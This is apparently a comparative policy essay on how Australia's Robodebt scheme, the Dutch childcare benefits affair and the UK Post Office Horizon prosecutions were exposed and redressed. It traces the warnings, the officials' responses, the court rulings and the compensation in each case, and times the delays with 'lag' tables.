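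Most of the people who warned publicly knew much less law. Around Christmas 2016, newspapers and social media carried many accounts of wrong debts, and some people had first heard of theirs from debt collectors. Recipients and volunteers shared these stories online as #NotMyDebt, which let people discover that they were not alone. Few recipients complained to the Ombudsman, whose office told the Parliament of Australia that it had received 331 complaints about the online system between November 2016 and March 2017. The department had sent debt notices under that system to 126,571 people in 2016 alone.

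### How the Ombudsman came to defend the scheme

These complaints led to an investigation. Glenn criticised the Department of Human Services (DHS) for unclear letters, inadequate staff training and poor planning, and recommended a full evaluation before it expanded the scheme. But he also concluded that the debts were "accurate, based on the information which is available to DHS at the time".

That standard of accuracy is strange, because the A$5,850 debt of the woman in the example would count as accurate until she found her payslips. The department knew only that she had earned A$26,000 in a year. Glenn acknowledged that averaging had overstated some people's debts, and noted that it had worked in others' favour. He also objected to critics who described as an "error rate" the roughly 20 per cent of cases in which the department raised no debt after contact with the recipient. He had a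 point, since the department had cleared a similar share of cases under its old procedure. But the department now demanded that recipients explain mismatches that its officers would previously have investigated.

Glenn reached his conclusion after officials had misled his office. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report on the officials referred to it by the royal commission, found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had misled the office intentionally. She left the 2014 legal advice out of the department's first reply, in February 2017. When the Ombudsman's office pressed for the advice, she supplied it but said that legislation was no longer necessary because Human Services had since changed its plans. Human Services had made no such change. Social Services also gave the Ombudsman new advice from one of its own lawyers, who considered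 averaging acceptable "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case in support.

For more than two years afterwards, ministers and officials cited the Ombudsman's report to answer criticism of the scheme from journalists, academics, welfare groups and a Senate committee. A complaint system had detected the problem within months, but the investigation it prompted made the scheme easier to defend.

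### Why the tribunal's rulings changed nothing

Carney had worked at the tribunal for almost 40 years and was alarmed when he read the budget papers announcing the scheme. The New Daily's *Flawed assumptions underpinned robodebt* (2023) reports that he ruled against the debts because an average was too weak as evidence and recipients had no duty to disprove it. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that appointed the royal commission, told Parliament that the tribunal began ruling against averaging in 2016.

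An appeal to the tribunal's second level would have made these unpublished rulings public. Recipients who had won had no reason to appeal, so only the losing side, Human Services, was likely to do so. If it accepted a loss, it had to correct only one debt, while an appeal risked a public finding against hundreds of thousands of others.

Carney testified that the department usually appealed quickly when a ruling threatened a major policy, but never did so over these debts. The royal commission found that not appealing left Social Services "shielded from the adverse publicity which would certainly have followed", according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. Neglect may partly explain the lack of appeals. Human Services was supposed to refer significant rulings to Social Services, which seems to have taken little interest in them until mid-2018.

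Carney's reasoning became public only after he left the tribunal, when he published an article setting out the legal case against averaging. Another member relied on the article in a 2018 ruling. The department referred this ruling to Social Services, which asked Clayton Utz for advice. In August the firm sent a draft stating that the law did not permit averaging. Social Services never had the draft finalised and did not act on it, and the scheme ran for another 15 months.

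The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish first-level social security decisions that involve significant conclusions of law. It also recommended that officials finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they decided not to.

### The two court cases

In February 2019 Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, announced a challenge in the Federal Court on behalf of Madeleine Masterton. The next month, the government's lawyers told Human Services that Masterton's income had varied, so averaging could not prove she owed anything. The department could argue the point and get a ruling, or recalculate her debt from other evidence and hope the case would end without one. It recalculated the debt and found that she owed nothing, much as it had done after its losses in the tribunal.

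This time, its lawyers also suggested asking the Solicitor-General, who gives the government its most authoritative legal advice. He advised in September that averaged income could not establish that a debt existed, or how large it was, without further evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. The employer's dates also had to match the period in which the person had earned the money.

The government then settled a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, and agreed to a court declaration that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt. On 19 November 2019, shortly before the settlement became formal, the minister for government services announced that the department would no longer raise debts based on averaged income alone.

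The government conceded before a contested hearing because it expected to lose, and the court's declaration would be public and apply to the method itself. It had been able to end individual cases by correcting the debt while the people bringing them were mostly on their own. Applicants with experienced lawyers and a test case to run were harder to persuade to drop their cases in return for a corrected debt.

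### The three lags

| Lag | Start and end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Warning lag | The first warning, in November 2014, came before the first pilot, in April 2015 | Zero |
| Response lag | November 2014 to 19 November 2019 | 5 years |
| Redress lag | 19 November 2019 until most of those affected had their money back or their debts cancelled | More than 8 months, probably less than 19 |

The start date makes little difference to the response lag. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme starts its history with the April 2015 pilot, while the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* uses July of that year. The 2014 advice came before both. A more generous calculation would start in December 2016, when the evidence became public, and still give a lag of almost three years.

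The redress lag is less certain because the refunds went out gradually. By 31 July 2020 the government had repaid more than 145,000 people, well under half of the 381,000 it eventually refunded. It had probably repaid most of them by June 2021, when the Federal Court approved a settlement that added interest.

Robodebt fits the human-dependence view in one respect, because the first warning came from people who knew the rules well, and the department's own staff and tribunal members repeated it. The ending is closer to what the policy-failure view predicts, since the practice lasted until a court case made it too expensive to defend. The same coalition of parties held office throughout, so stopping the practice did not require a change of government. The self-correction view fits the slow response least well and the refunds best, since the government returned the money fairly quickly once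 it had stopped defending the practice.

### Refunds and two settlements

The government did not offer refunds when it stopped averaging. Recipients began a class action the same day, led by Katherine Prygodicz, whom the department had twice pursued for more than A$14,000. In May 2020 the Solicitor-General advised that the government was bound to lose the claim that it had unjustly enriched itself. The government then announced that it would refund what people had paid and cancel the unpaid debts, which meant writing off A$1.751 billion.

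The government settled the class action in November 2020, on the day the trial was due to begin. It agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The payments to recipients were interest on the money the department had taken and did not cover the distress the demands had caused.

The royal commission's work led to more compensation. Its hearings showed that officials had known much more than the class action's lawyers could prove in 2020 and had tried to mislead those investigating the scheme. Because of this evidence, Gordon Legal, the law firm running the case, appealed against the earlier settlement in September 2024. In 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation, and the Federal Court approved the agreement on 23 June 2026. Services Australia's *New robodebt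 class action settlement* also lists A$13.5 million for legal costs and up to A$60 million to administer the compensation, both to be paid by the government, which explains the A$548.5 million total in some accounts.

The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered for a share of the second settlement, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that those who did not register would get nothing. Since the scheme affected an estimated 450,000 people, most of them will probably receive no compensation from this settlement.

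Gordon Legal expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. From mid-2028, it expects to start paying people who chose an individual assessment. If redress includes compensation for harm as well as a refund, some victims will have waited more than eight years after the averaging stopped. The redress lag may never end by that measure, because most of those harmed did not register.

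### The corruption findings

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission in July 2023. The anti-corruption commission initially decided not to investigate because it thought it was unlikely to find significant new evidence, SBS News reported in *Robodebt referrals will not be pursued by federal corruption watchdog*. It later reversed that decision and opened an investigation in April 2025. A deputy commissioner led the investigation because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. Her team interviewed or examined more than 40 witnesses, including all six, and obtained admissions that the royal commission had not.

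The National Anti-Corruption Commission published its report on 11 March 2026. It made two findings of serious corrupt conduct, one about Wilson's dealings with the Ombudsman and the other about Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for checking payments. In 2015 Withnell told Social Services officials that the scheme would not involve averaging, although he knew that averaging would be central to it. The commission concluded that he had set out to mislead them. It was not satisfied that he had intended to mislead Cabinet's expenditure committee, because colleagues may by then have persuaded him that the scheme needed no new law.

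The National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC) cleared four people: Campbell, Morrison, Human Services' chief lawyer Annette Musolino, and Catherine Halbert of Social Services. The royal commission, however, had found that Halbert knowingly took part in conduct that was intended to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect. Morrison wrote in his *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* (2026) that the NACC's report cleared him of misleading Cabinet. The NACC examined only particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018, and did not set out to judge the scheme as a whole.

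The commission explained that it would have referred Withnell and Wilson to prosecutors if there had been enough admissible evidence. It makes findings on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, and prosecutors cannot legally use what the two said in the commission's investigation. Withnell had told the commission that he drafted the changes that made averaging seem to disappear from the plan, and Wilson had conceded that she probably left out the 2014 advice. The commission thought a jury would have had reasonable doubt without those statements. The rule against using them encourages witnesses to be candid, and in this case it helped to establish what had happened but made prosecution unlikely.

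The commission made no recommendations of its own. It considered that the government had already carried out the royal commission's proposals on Cabinet submissions and on dealing with the Ombudsman, and that these should be enough to prevent similar corruption. In 2017, the department had taken A$11,500 from Felicity de Somerville's bank account without warning. She told reporters that the decision not to pursue charges was "grossly disappointing" (Michael West Media, *‘Grossly disappointing’*, 2026).

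## How the Dutch benefits affair was exposed and stopped

The false debts in the Dutch benefits affair came from three practices that people often conflate, whereas Robodebt's came from a single formula. The Dutch tax authority demanded repayment of a whole year's childcare benefit over a small error, stopped payments to every client of a childcare agency it suspected, and used a computer model to choose applications for checking. Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, a commentary on public registers of algorithms, wrote that the government fell because the tax office had relied on automated systems that wrongly accused thousands of families. Only the computer model fits that description. The practices also started and ended at different times, so each has its own warning lag and response lag.

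In November 2020, ministers and senior officials testified under oath about their part in the affair to a committee of the Dutch parliament, the Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag. The committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice", 2020), is the main account of what politicians knew.

### A whole year's benefit for one missing receipt

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of parents' childcare costs in advance, covering the largest share for those with the lowest incomes. Parents must pay the rest. Under the *all-or-nothing* practice, the tax authority's benefits department cancelled the entire year's benefit if a parent could not show that she had paid her full contribution, or if a signature was missing.

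Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year and the benefit covers 90 per cent. The state pays €10,800 and she owes €1,200, but she has receipts for only €900 of her share. Under the all-or-nothing practice, the department sets her benefit at zero and demands back the €10,800, which she has already spent on childcare. The proportional method that replaced it in December 2019 bases the benefit on the costs she has actually paid. She can document €11,700, so she keeps 90 per cent of that, or €10,530, and repays €270, one-fortieth of what the old practice demanded for the same missing €300.

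If the department found the same gap three years in a row, she would owe €32,400. Uijlenbroek (2020), a former head of the tax authority, told the committee in his written statement (*Schriftelijke verklaring van J.J.M. Uijlenbroek*) that many parents got into trouble between 2010 and 2015 and that some had to repay tens of thousands of euros.

A parent with such a debt could normally ask for instalments she could afford, and after two years the authority stopped actively collecting whatever was left. It refused this arrangement if it thought she had acted with intent or gross negligence. The mother would then have had to pay €450 a month for 24 months, and if she fell behind, the authority could seize her car or force the sale of her home. Between 2012 and 2019 it labelled between 25,000 and 35,000 people as having acted with intent or gross negligence. The government later reviewed a sample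 and found the label unjustified by 2020 standards in 94 per cent of cases. In a February 2016 memo, officials had proposed applying the label without any check to every parent who owed more than €3,000, to quickly clear 7,000 requests for affordable instalments. When the committee reported, nobody had yet established what became of that proposal.

### Every client of a suspected agency

In the spring of 2013, Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to collect rent and healthcare benefits. Ministers promised to be tougher. The tax authority set up a team called the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF) to pursue organisers of large-scale fraud, such as the owners of bogus childcare agencies. The benefits department also received €25 million for extra checks, and it had to earn that sum back every year by reducing wrongful payments.

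When the CAF suspected an agency, the department could stop benefits for all its clients before examining any of the families. It then asked the parents for documents and rejected their claims for even minor defects. Senior officials called this the "80/20" approach because they assumed that 80 per cent of the clients were in the wrong and 20 per cent were not. Nobody had calculated these figures. Even if the figures were right, officials were knowingly stopping benefits for innocent families, who made up a fifth of the clients.

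The director-general of the time testified that he had accepted this on condition that people could get wrong decisions corrected. In practice they rarely could, because the letters were unclear, the department handled objections slowly, and its reviews were not independent of the person who had made the decision. The best-known case, CAF 11, affected 232 families. Investigators had consulted prosecutors and concluded that the childcare agency had not committed fraud, but the department pursued the agency's clients anyway.

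### A model that chose whom to check

The risk model used several dozen indicators to compare new applications with past ones that staff had classed as correct or incorrect. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that, from at least March 2016 until October 2018, one indicator recorded whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The authority judged this use of nationality improper and discriminatory.

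The model probably also learned some of the department's harshness. If staff classed an application as incorrect because a signature was missing, the model would have learned to look for applications like it.

No official count shows what share of victims each practice accounts for. The committee's terms of reference left out risk profiles and blacklists, and the officials who later assessed the victims did not assign each one a single cause. Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament, explains that parents often suffered on several grounds at once. The mother in the example might have come to the department's attention through the model or her agency, and then lost everything because of the all-or-nothing practice.

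By the end of 2025 the Dutch human rights institute had ruled on 31 individual discrimination complaints and found unlawful discrimination in 28, nearly always indirect. These cases don't show what proportion of all parents faced discrimination, because the people who complain are those who already suspect it.

### How judges closed off the alternatives

The law did not require the all-or-nothing practice. The Council of State advises on bills, and a separate division of it serves as the highest administrative court. In 2004 the Council recommended that the new benefits law include a hardship clause for distressing or unforeseen cases. The cabinet refused, arguing that the benefits department handled so many payments that it had to work like a machine. Parliament considered adding the clause itself but passed the law without it.

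In 2009 the department asked the state's lawyer whether it could set a benefit at zero when a parent had not paid her contribution. He replied that the department should judge each case individually and could award part of the benefit, though the strict reading, under which the parent would get nothing, was arguable. The department chose the strict reading because it regarded these parents as fraudsters, and defended it in court. When the Council of State's judges did not reject it, the department took this as permission to continue. It began to apply the same reading to cases with administrative defects, and the judges accepted this too.

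These rulings soon limited what ministers thought they could do. In late 2012, officials advised Frans Weekers, the state secretary (junior minister) responsible for the tax authority, not to reclaim every year's benefit from parents at an agency called Appelbloesem. Weekers wanted to be even more lenient and collect only the missing contributions. But on 19 December the Council of State upheld full repayment. His officials then told him that the law left no other option, and he gave way. About three years earlier, the state's lawyer had called that reading of the law merely arguable.

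In Australia, tribunal members ruled against averaging, but the department kept using it. Dutch parents had a harder problem because those who appealed lost, and each loss gave officials another precedent to use against the next parent. The inquiry committee concluded that officials and judges had reinforced each other for years. It found that the administrative courts had contributed substantially to a harsh practice that the law did not require, and had neglected their duty to protect individuals. It was especially struck that, until October 2019, judges had reasoned away the general principles of good administration, including proportionality, the principle that a decision should not harm someone out of proportion to its purpose.

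A second parliamentary inquiry, into Dutch fraud policy more broadly, published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. It too held the courts responsible alongside the government and parliament.

### The warnings and what became of them

| Date | Who gave the warning | What they said | What was done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | Council of State, as adviser | The law needed a hardship clause | Cabinet and parliament left it out |
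| 2009 | The state's lawyer | Each case needed individual judgment | The department chose the strict reading |
| August 2013 | Officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs | Full repayment was a severe penalty for parents who had not known the rules | The law stayed the same |
| Late 2014 | Tax officials | All-or-nothing could cause parents great financial trouble | Social Affairs officials opposed a change, and the plan lapsed |
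| March 2017 | Sandra Palmen, the benefits department's legal coordinator | The department had made mistakes in CAF 11 and should compensate parents | Nobody told the state secretary |
| August 2017 | National Ombudsman | The department had treated 232 families with disproportionate harshness | Officials called the case isolated |
| May 2018 | Members of parliament | They asked about the label of intent or gross negligence | The government replied in general terms |
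| August 2019 | Socialist Party | It presented a dossier on the affair | Details reached the state secretary in October and November |
| 2020 | Data protection authority | The risk model's use of nationality was discriminatory | The use had already ended |

The 2014 proposal failed almost by accident. Weekers's successor, Eric Wiebes, supported it and was willing to raise it with the minister for social affairs if their officials could not agree. The officials did not agree, but Wiebes forgot about it and nobody reminded him.

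Palmen wrote her memo to the department's management five months before the Ombudsman published his report. In September 2017 parliament asked whether parents had suffered needlessly when the department stopped their benefits, and Wiebes replied that there was no sign of it. He later told the committee that this answer was idiotic. Palmen is now the state secretary in charge of compensating the parents.

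Menno Snel succeeded Wiebes that October. His officials told him that in 2016 the department had changed how it stopped benefits for groups. The department had stopped payments to the CAF 11 families as a group. The officials advised Snel that parents who had been entitled to the benefit could have an apology and apply individually for damages, but the department refused to compensate the families as a group.

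People outside the government kept pursuing the case. The lawyer Eva González Pérez represented parents in the CAF 11 case. Iris van Domselaar says in the University of Amsterdam interview that she does not know where the country would be without González Pérez's work. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt of the governing Christian Democrats and Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party, pressed ministers for answers while reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated. The committee, of which Leijten was a member, found no sign that officials had volunteered information to ministers about the label of intent or gross negligence. Officials provided it only when someone outside the ministry asked.

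The committee found that even when parliament asked explicit questions, it repeatedly received late, incomplete or incorrect information, and that officials sometimes chose what to release based on the legal or political result they wanted. Officials also stretched an exemption meant to protect civil servants' personal policy opinions.

### How the practices ended

In March 2019, Snel began to doubt that CAF 11 was an isolated case. In June he learned that the department had wrongly treated the parents in that case as potential fraudsters from the start, and over the summer he heard of similar problems elsewhere. He still let forced debt collection continue in the other CAF cases until parliament pressed him to pause it in early November.

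On 9 October, Snel and the state secretary for social affairs decided to work out a proportional method. The Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing approach two weeks later, on 23 October, and the new rules took effect on 25 December. Officials had spent years citing the court's rulings as a reason ministers could not act. It is hard to say who would have moved first without pressure from parliament and the press, but the timing suggests that the court did not force the government to stop.

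On 14 November a government advisory committee found that the department's conduct in CAF 11 had amounted to institutional bias.

The cabinet took political responsibility later. Five days after the parliamentary committee reported in December 2020, it promised every affected parent €30,000 within four months, according to the trade publisher Nextens. The entire cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021, the day it sent parliament its formal response (Rijksoverheid, *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'*, 2021). In the debate that followed, one speaker warned that replacing one or a few people would not solve the problem (Tweede Kamer, *Verklaring van de minister-president en verslag van de ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag*, 2021). An election was already due in March, and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government.

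### The recovery operation in 2026

About 69,600 parents applied for compensation. The government had recognised 43,753 of them as victims by the end of 2025, according to the official progress report *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Palmen, 2026). Some news reports still give the older figure of 26,000 families. A quick first test missed a third of the recognised parents, about 14,740, and officials identified them only in a fuller assessment that included the parent's own account.

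The average award from the assessments was about €40,400. Each award includes €500 for every half-year that the problems lasted, up to the date of the decision, so the state's delays have increased the amount it pays. By the end of 2025, parents and others had lodged 19,903 objections, and officials had dealt with 11,200 of them.

The government has budgeted €11.3 billion for the operation from 2020 to 2028. The assessment awards make up only about €1.8 billion of that. The rest covers such things as cancelled debts, payments to more than 115,000 children, claims for further damage, help from local councils and the operation's staff, who numbered almost 1,900 at the end of 2025.

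The number of genuine victims is in dispute. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had received compensation they were not entitled to. The dispute is about parents who lost their benefit because, according to the department's files, they had not answered its letters. Officials recognised some of these parents as victims when they could not prove that the letters had been sent. The officials had not used a database of sent mail that government auditors later found reliable. Palmen calls NRC's account incorrect and incomplete. She says the database records that a standard letter went out but not whether or how the parent responded. Settling the number would require reassessing every parent, which she refuses to do because it would cause them great distress.

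The slowest part is compensation for further damage, such as lost income or the loss of a home. The government expects about 26,000 claims. It has moved parents out of the queue for the original damage commission, which would have needed another ten to twenty years. It now offers two main routes. One, a government scheme called MijnHerstel, opened in December 2025. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026), the next progress report, describes the scheme as speeding up, but by early July only about 75 parents had signed a settlement.

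The other route is SGH, a foundation set up by Princess Laurentien that interviews each parent. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that SGH completes about 300 claims a month and needs to complete at least 675 a month for every eligible parent to have an offer by the end of 2027. According to Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026), the government will probably miss that deadline, and each year of delay would cost around €200 million.

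Parents can claim penalty payments when the state takes too long to decide. But in June 2026 the Council of State concluded that these penalties no longer worked as an incentive.

Practical help is also slow to arrive. IamExpat's *Over 4.000 childcare benefit scandal victims still await Dutch aid* says affected children and young people in Amsterdam wait an average of 15 months for support from the council.

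Compensation cannot repair some of the harm. EenVandaag's *Kinderen toeslagenaffaire willen onderzoek naar hun uithuisplaatsing* cites an estimate that child protection services removed almost 5,000 children from affected families, of whom only 5 per cent have returned. An official commission concluded in 2025 that the affair had played a large part in many of these removals. Researchers at the University of Groningen have offered since 2022 to review the files, but the government has not agreed.

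### The three lags

| Practice | Warning lag | Response lag |
|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing repayment | Zero: the state's lawyer advised against it in 2009, before the department adopted it | About 10 years, to 23 October 2019 |
| Group investigations by the CAF | About 2 years: senior officials noted the harm to innocent parents in 2015 | About 4 years, to the pause in forced collection in November 2019 |
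| Nationality in the risk model | About 4 years, from March 2016 to the regulator's finding in 2020 | None: the use ended in October 2018 |

The entry for the group investigations is the least certain. The department had sometimes stopped benefits for whole groups before the CAF existed, which would lengthen the warning lag. If officials were right that they changed the method in 2016, the response lag for stopping payments was only about a year, though the families' debts remained. The 2015 note was also more a reminder to tell politicians about a "dilemma" than a warning, and it eventually disappeared from the officials' to-do list.

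The model's fault took longer to come to light than those of the other two practices, and a regulator with investigative powers had to establish it. But a lawyer had pointed out the alternative to the strict reading of the law at the start, so better detection would have done little to shorten the ten years that followed.

The three practices share one redress lag because the government compensates parents without separating the causes. It took between 3 years 2 months and 4 years 10 months from October 2019 for most of the recognised parents to have a completed assessment. By the end of 2022 officials had completed only 20,435 assessments, fewer than half the number of parents they eventually recognised. By August 2024 they had completed enough that most of those parents must have been included. Many had received their €30,000 earlier, and for six in ten the assessment added nothing to it.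 If redress includes compensation for further damage, the lag will probably exceed eight years.

Australia repaid most Robodebt victims in under two years, largely because its department knew how much it had taken from each person and could return that amount. The Dutch government also promised to compensate people for the harm the debts had done to their lives, which required asking each family about that harm.

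## How the Post Office prosecutions were exposed and overturned

In Britain, Horizon's figures were wrong, whereas in Australia and the Netherlands officials applied an unlawful or needlessly harsh rule to mostly correct figures. An error of fact ought to be easier to expose than a disputed point of law, but only Fujitsu and the Post Office had the records that could reveal Horizon's errors.

### From a stuck screen to a £24,000 shortfall

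Subpostmasters are self-employed and run their branches under a contract with the Post Office, often alongside a shop. According to an early High Court judgment in their lawsuit, the Post Office introduced Horizon in about 1999 or 2000 and required them to use it. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If the subpostmaster counted less than that, the branch had a shortfall.

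In *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019), the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that bugs in Horizon had created false shortfalls. The Dalmellington bug, named after a Scottish village and covered in the judgment's *Technical Appendix*, affected subpostmasters who ran a second, part-time counter, for instance in a village hall, and carried cash to it from the main branch.

1. An employee put £8,000 in a pouch with a barcode and took it to the second counter.
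2. There she scanned the barcode. Horizon added £8,000 to that counter's cash and printed a receipt.
3. Horizon should then have returned to its main menu. Because an earlier log-on routine had not closed properly, the same screen stayed up, so she pressed Enter again.
4. Each press added another £8,000. After four entries, Horizon showed that the counter had received £32,000.
5. The pouch had held only £8,000, so the accounts showed a shortfall of £24,000.

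After this happened in October 2015, Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 duplicated entries at 88 branches, going back to 2010. The Post Office or the branches had already corrected 108 of them.

The Dalmellington bug was fairly easy to recognise, because the same pouch appeared in the accounts four times. Other bugs were much harder for a subpostmaster to spot. The "receipts and payments mismatch" bug could remove a discrepancy from the branch's screen but leave it in the Post Office's central accounts, so the subpostmaster would think her books balanced. Fraser's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) dates most incidents of this bug to between August and October 2010.

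Post Office and Fujitsu staff discussed the mismatch bug that autumn and warned in their notes that it could affect court cases in which subpostmasters disputed Horizon's figures. In October Seema Misra, who had run the branch in West Byfleet, Surrey, went on trial for stealing £74,000. The prosecution did not tell her lawyers about the bug. The jury convicted her, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

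### How a shortfall became a crime

The standard contract made subpostmasters liable for losses caused by their own negligence, carelessness or error, but the Post Office told them they had to make good every shortfall, whatever the cause. A subpostmaster could not begin a new accounting period without dealing with any shortfall. She could pay it from her own money, accept it as a debt to the Post Office, or declare that the missing cash was there.

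Subpostmasters who could not afford to repay a shortfall shown by the Horizon accounting system sometimes declared that their accounts balanced, hoping the error would correct itself. They could then be charged with false accounting, even if no money had ever been missing. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000, and it doubled as she followed the instructions. The Post Office eventually charged her with stealing £36,000, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after prosecutors agreed to drop the theft charge, on condition that she repaid the money and did not blame Horizon.

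In England and Wales, the Post Office investigated these cases and prosecuted most of them itself. Normally the police investigate a crime and a separate public prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. The Post Office was also the one claiming the money, had chosen the computer system, and decided what evidence to give the defence. Public prosecutors brought the cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland, but they relied on what the Post Office told them about Horizon.

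### The presumption that computers work

English courts presume that a machine was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 made an exception for computers in criminal trials, requiring anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly.

The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement. It thought the rule was hard to satisfy for large systems and did little to catch data-entry errors, the most common kind of mistake. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999, and the repeal took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon. The older presumption then applied to computers as well.

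The defence can rebut the presumption by producing some evidence of a fault, and the prosecution then has to prove that the system was reliable. That is reasonable for a speed camera, which an engineer can test, but a subpostmaster had only her own accounts. She needed Fujitsu's fault records to show that Horizon was unreliable, but she first needed evidence of a fault to persuade a court that those records mattered. Prosecutors had a duty to disclose evidence that might help the defence, and the presumption would have done less damage if the Post Office had met that duty.

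From January to April 2025, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on how to change the presumption. It suggested leaving the rule alone for evidence such as text messages and breathalyser readings, and concentrating on more complicated software. The presumption still applied during the consultation, as the 2024 Act that quashed the subpostmasters' convictions had not changed it. *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*, which the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade published in October 2026, contains measures on compensation and older software but not on the rules of evidence.

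### Twenty years of warnings

Software developers gave the first warnings. *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026), by Freeths, the law firm that represented the subpostmasters, dates the first errors to 1996, three years before Horizon was used nationwide. In 1998 an internal review at the Fujitsu-owned company building Horizon criticised the quality of its accounting software. The public inquiry later heard that the Post Office also knew of bugs when it introduced the system, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal inquiry to publish first findings this summer*.

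| Date | Who gave the warning | What they said | What was done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Developers reviewing Horizon | The accounting software was of poor quality | The national launch went ahead |
| From 2000 | Subpostmasters, including Alan Bates | Horizon showed shortfalls they could not explain | The Post Office demanded payment, and ended Bates's contract in 2003 |
| Early 2004 | Jason Coyne, computer expert | Equipment at the Cleveleys branch was defective | The Post Office settled the case confidentially |
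| May 2009 | *Computer Weekly* | Seven subpostmasters had suffered unexplained losses | The Post Office defended Horizon |
| September 2009 | Bates and other subpostmasters | They had the same problem and would campaign together | MPs took up the issue, which led to a review in 2012 |
| July 2013 | Second Sight, forensic accountants | Two bugs had affected 76 branches | The Post Office set up a mediation scheme, then dismissed the firm in 2015 |
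| July 2013 | Simon Clarke, barrister | The main expert witness had withheld known bugs | The Post Office stopped using the witness but did not tell those already convicted |
| August 2015 | Richard Roll, former Fujitsu engineer | Fujitsu could alter branch accounts remotely | The Post Office denied it |

The Cleveleys case could have ended the affair within five years. The Post Office had dismissed Julie Wolstenholme, who ran the branch in Lancashire, and sued her to recover its equipment. She said that Horizon was faulty. Coyne, an independent expert instructed for both sides, reviewed about 90 records of her calls for help and concluded that 63 were without doubt about system failures. The Post Office paid her £187,000 to settle and continued to prosecute others, who could not use Coyne's findings in their defence because the settlement was confidential.

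Three years later the Post Office won a civil claim for about £26,000 against Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Bridlington who could not afford a lawyer. The judge also ordered him to pay £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him. Anyone thinking of challenging Horizon could read about Castleton's case but not Wolstenholme's.

Many subpostmasters said the helpline had told them nobody else was having such trouble. The first *Computer Weekly* article disproved that, and four months later Bates and others formed what became the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. This supports Jedlička's expectation that people resist once they recognise a shared grievance. Even so, the alliance took three years to get an independent review and ten to win in court.

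Clarke's advice had the greatest effect on the prosecutions. He worked for a law firm that prosecuted for the Post Office. He learned that Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer, had told Second Sight about bugs that Jenkins had not mentioned in his evidence to courts. Clarke advised that Jenkins had breached his duty as an expert witness and that the Post Office should not rely on him again. Prosecutions based on Horizon soon dwindled, and by 2015 they had stopped. The Post Office had some past cases reviewed but did not disclose the advice until November 2020, when people were appealing against their convictions. In the meantime, hundreds of people still had convictions that the Post Office had good reason to doubt.

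### What the lawsuit made available

Bates and 554 others sued the Post Office in the High Court. A litigation funder paid their costs in return for a share of any winnings. In March 2017 the court made an order that let it decide the issues their claims had in common (High Court), so no subpostmaster had to prove everything about Horizon alone.

Helpline callers, MPs and Second Sight had all depended on what the Post Office chose to reveal. In the lawsuit, the court could order it to hand over documents, and the subpostmasters' barristers could question its witnesses under oath. The most useful documents were Fujitsu's *known error log*, which told support staff how to recognise faults, and its records of individual faults. The Post Office had at first dismissed the log as irrelevant. Coyne, now the subpostmasters' expert, used the log and the fault records to trace bugs across many branches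 and years.

The lawsuit also settled whether Fujitsu staff had *remote access*, meaning they could change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office had long denied this, and its denial supported the prosecutions because a shortfall looked more like theft if nobody outside the branch could have changed the accounts. Roll testified that he and his colleagues had made such changes while he worked at Fujitsu from 2001 to 2004. Other Fujitsu evidence supported him, and Fraser found that Fujitsu staff did have remote access.

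Fraser gave two main judgments. In March 2019 he ruled that, under the standard contract, the Post Office had to prove a subpostmaster was at fault before it could demand payment. During the next trial, the Post Office asked him to step down for apparent bias. He refused, and the Court of Appeal rejected the Post Office's challenge. In the second judgment, that December, he listed 29 bugs and concluded that the original version of Horizon "was not remotely robust".

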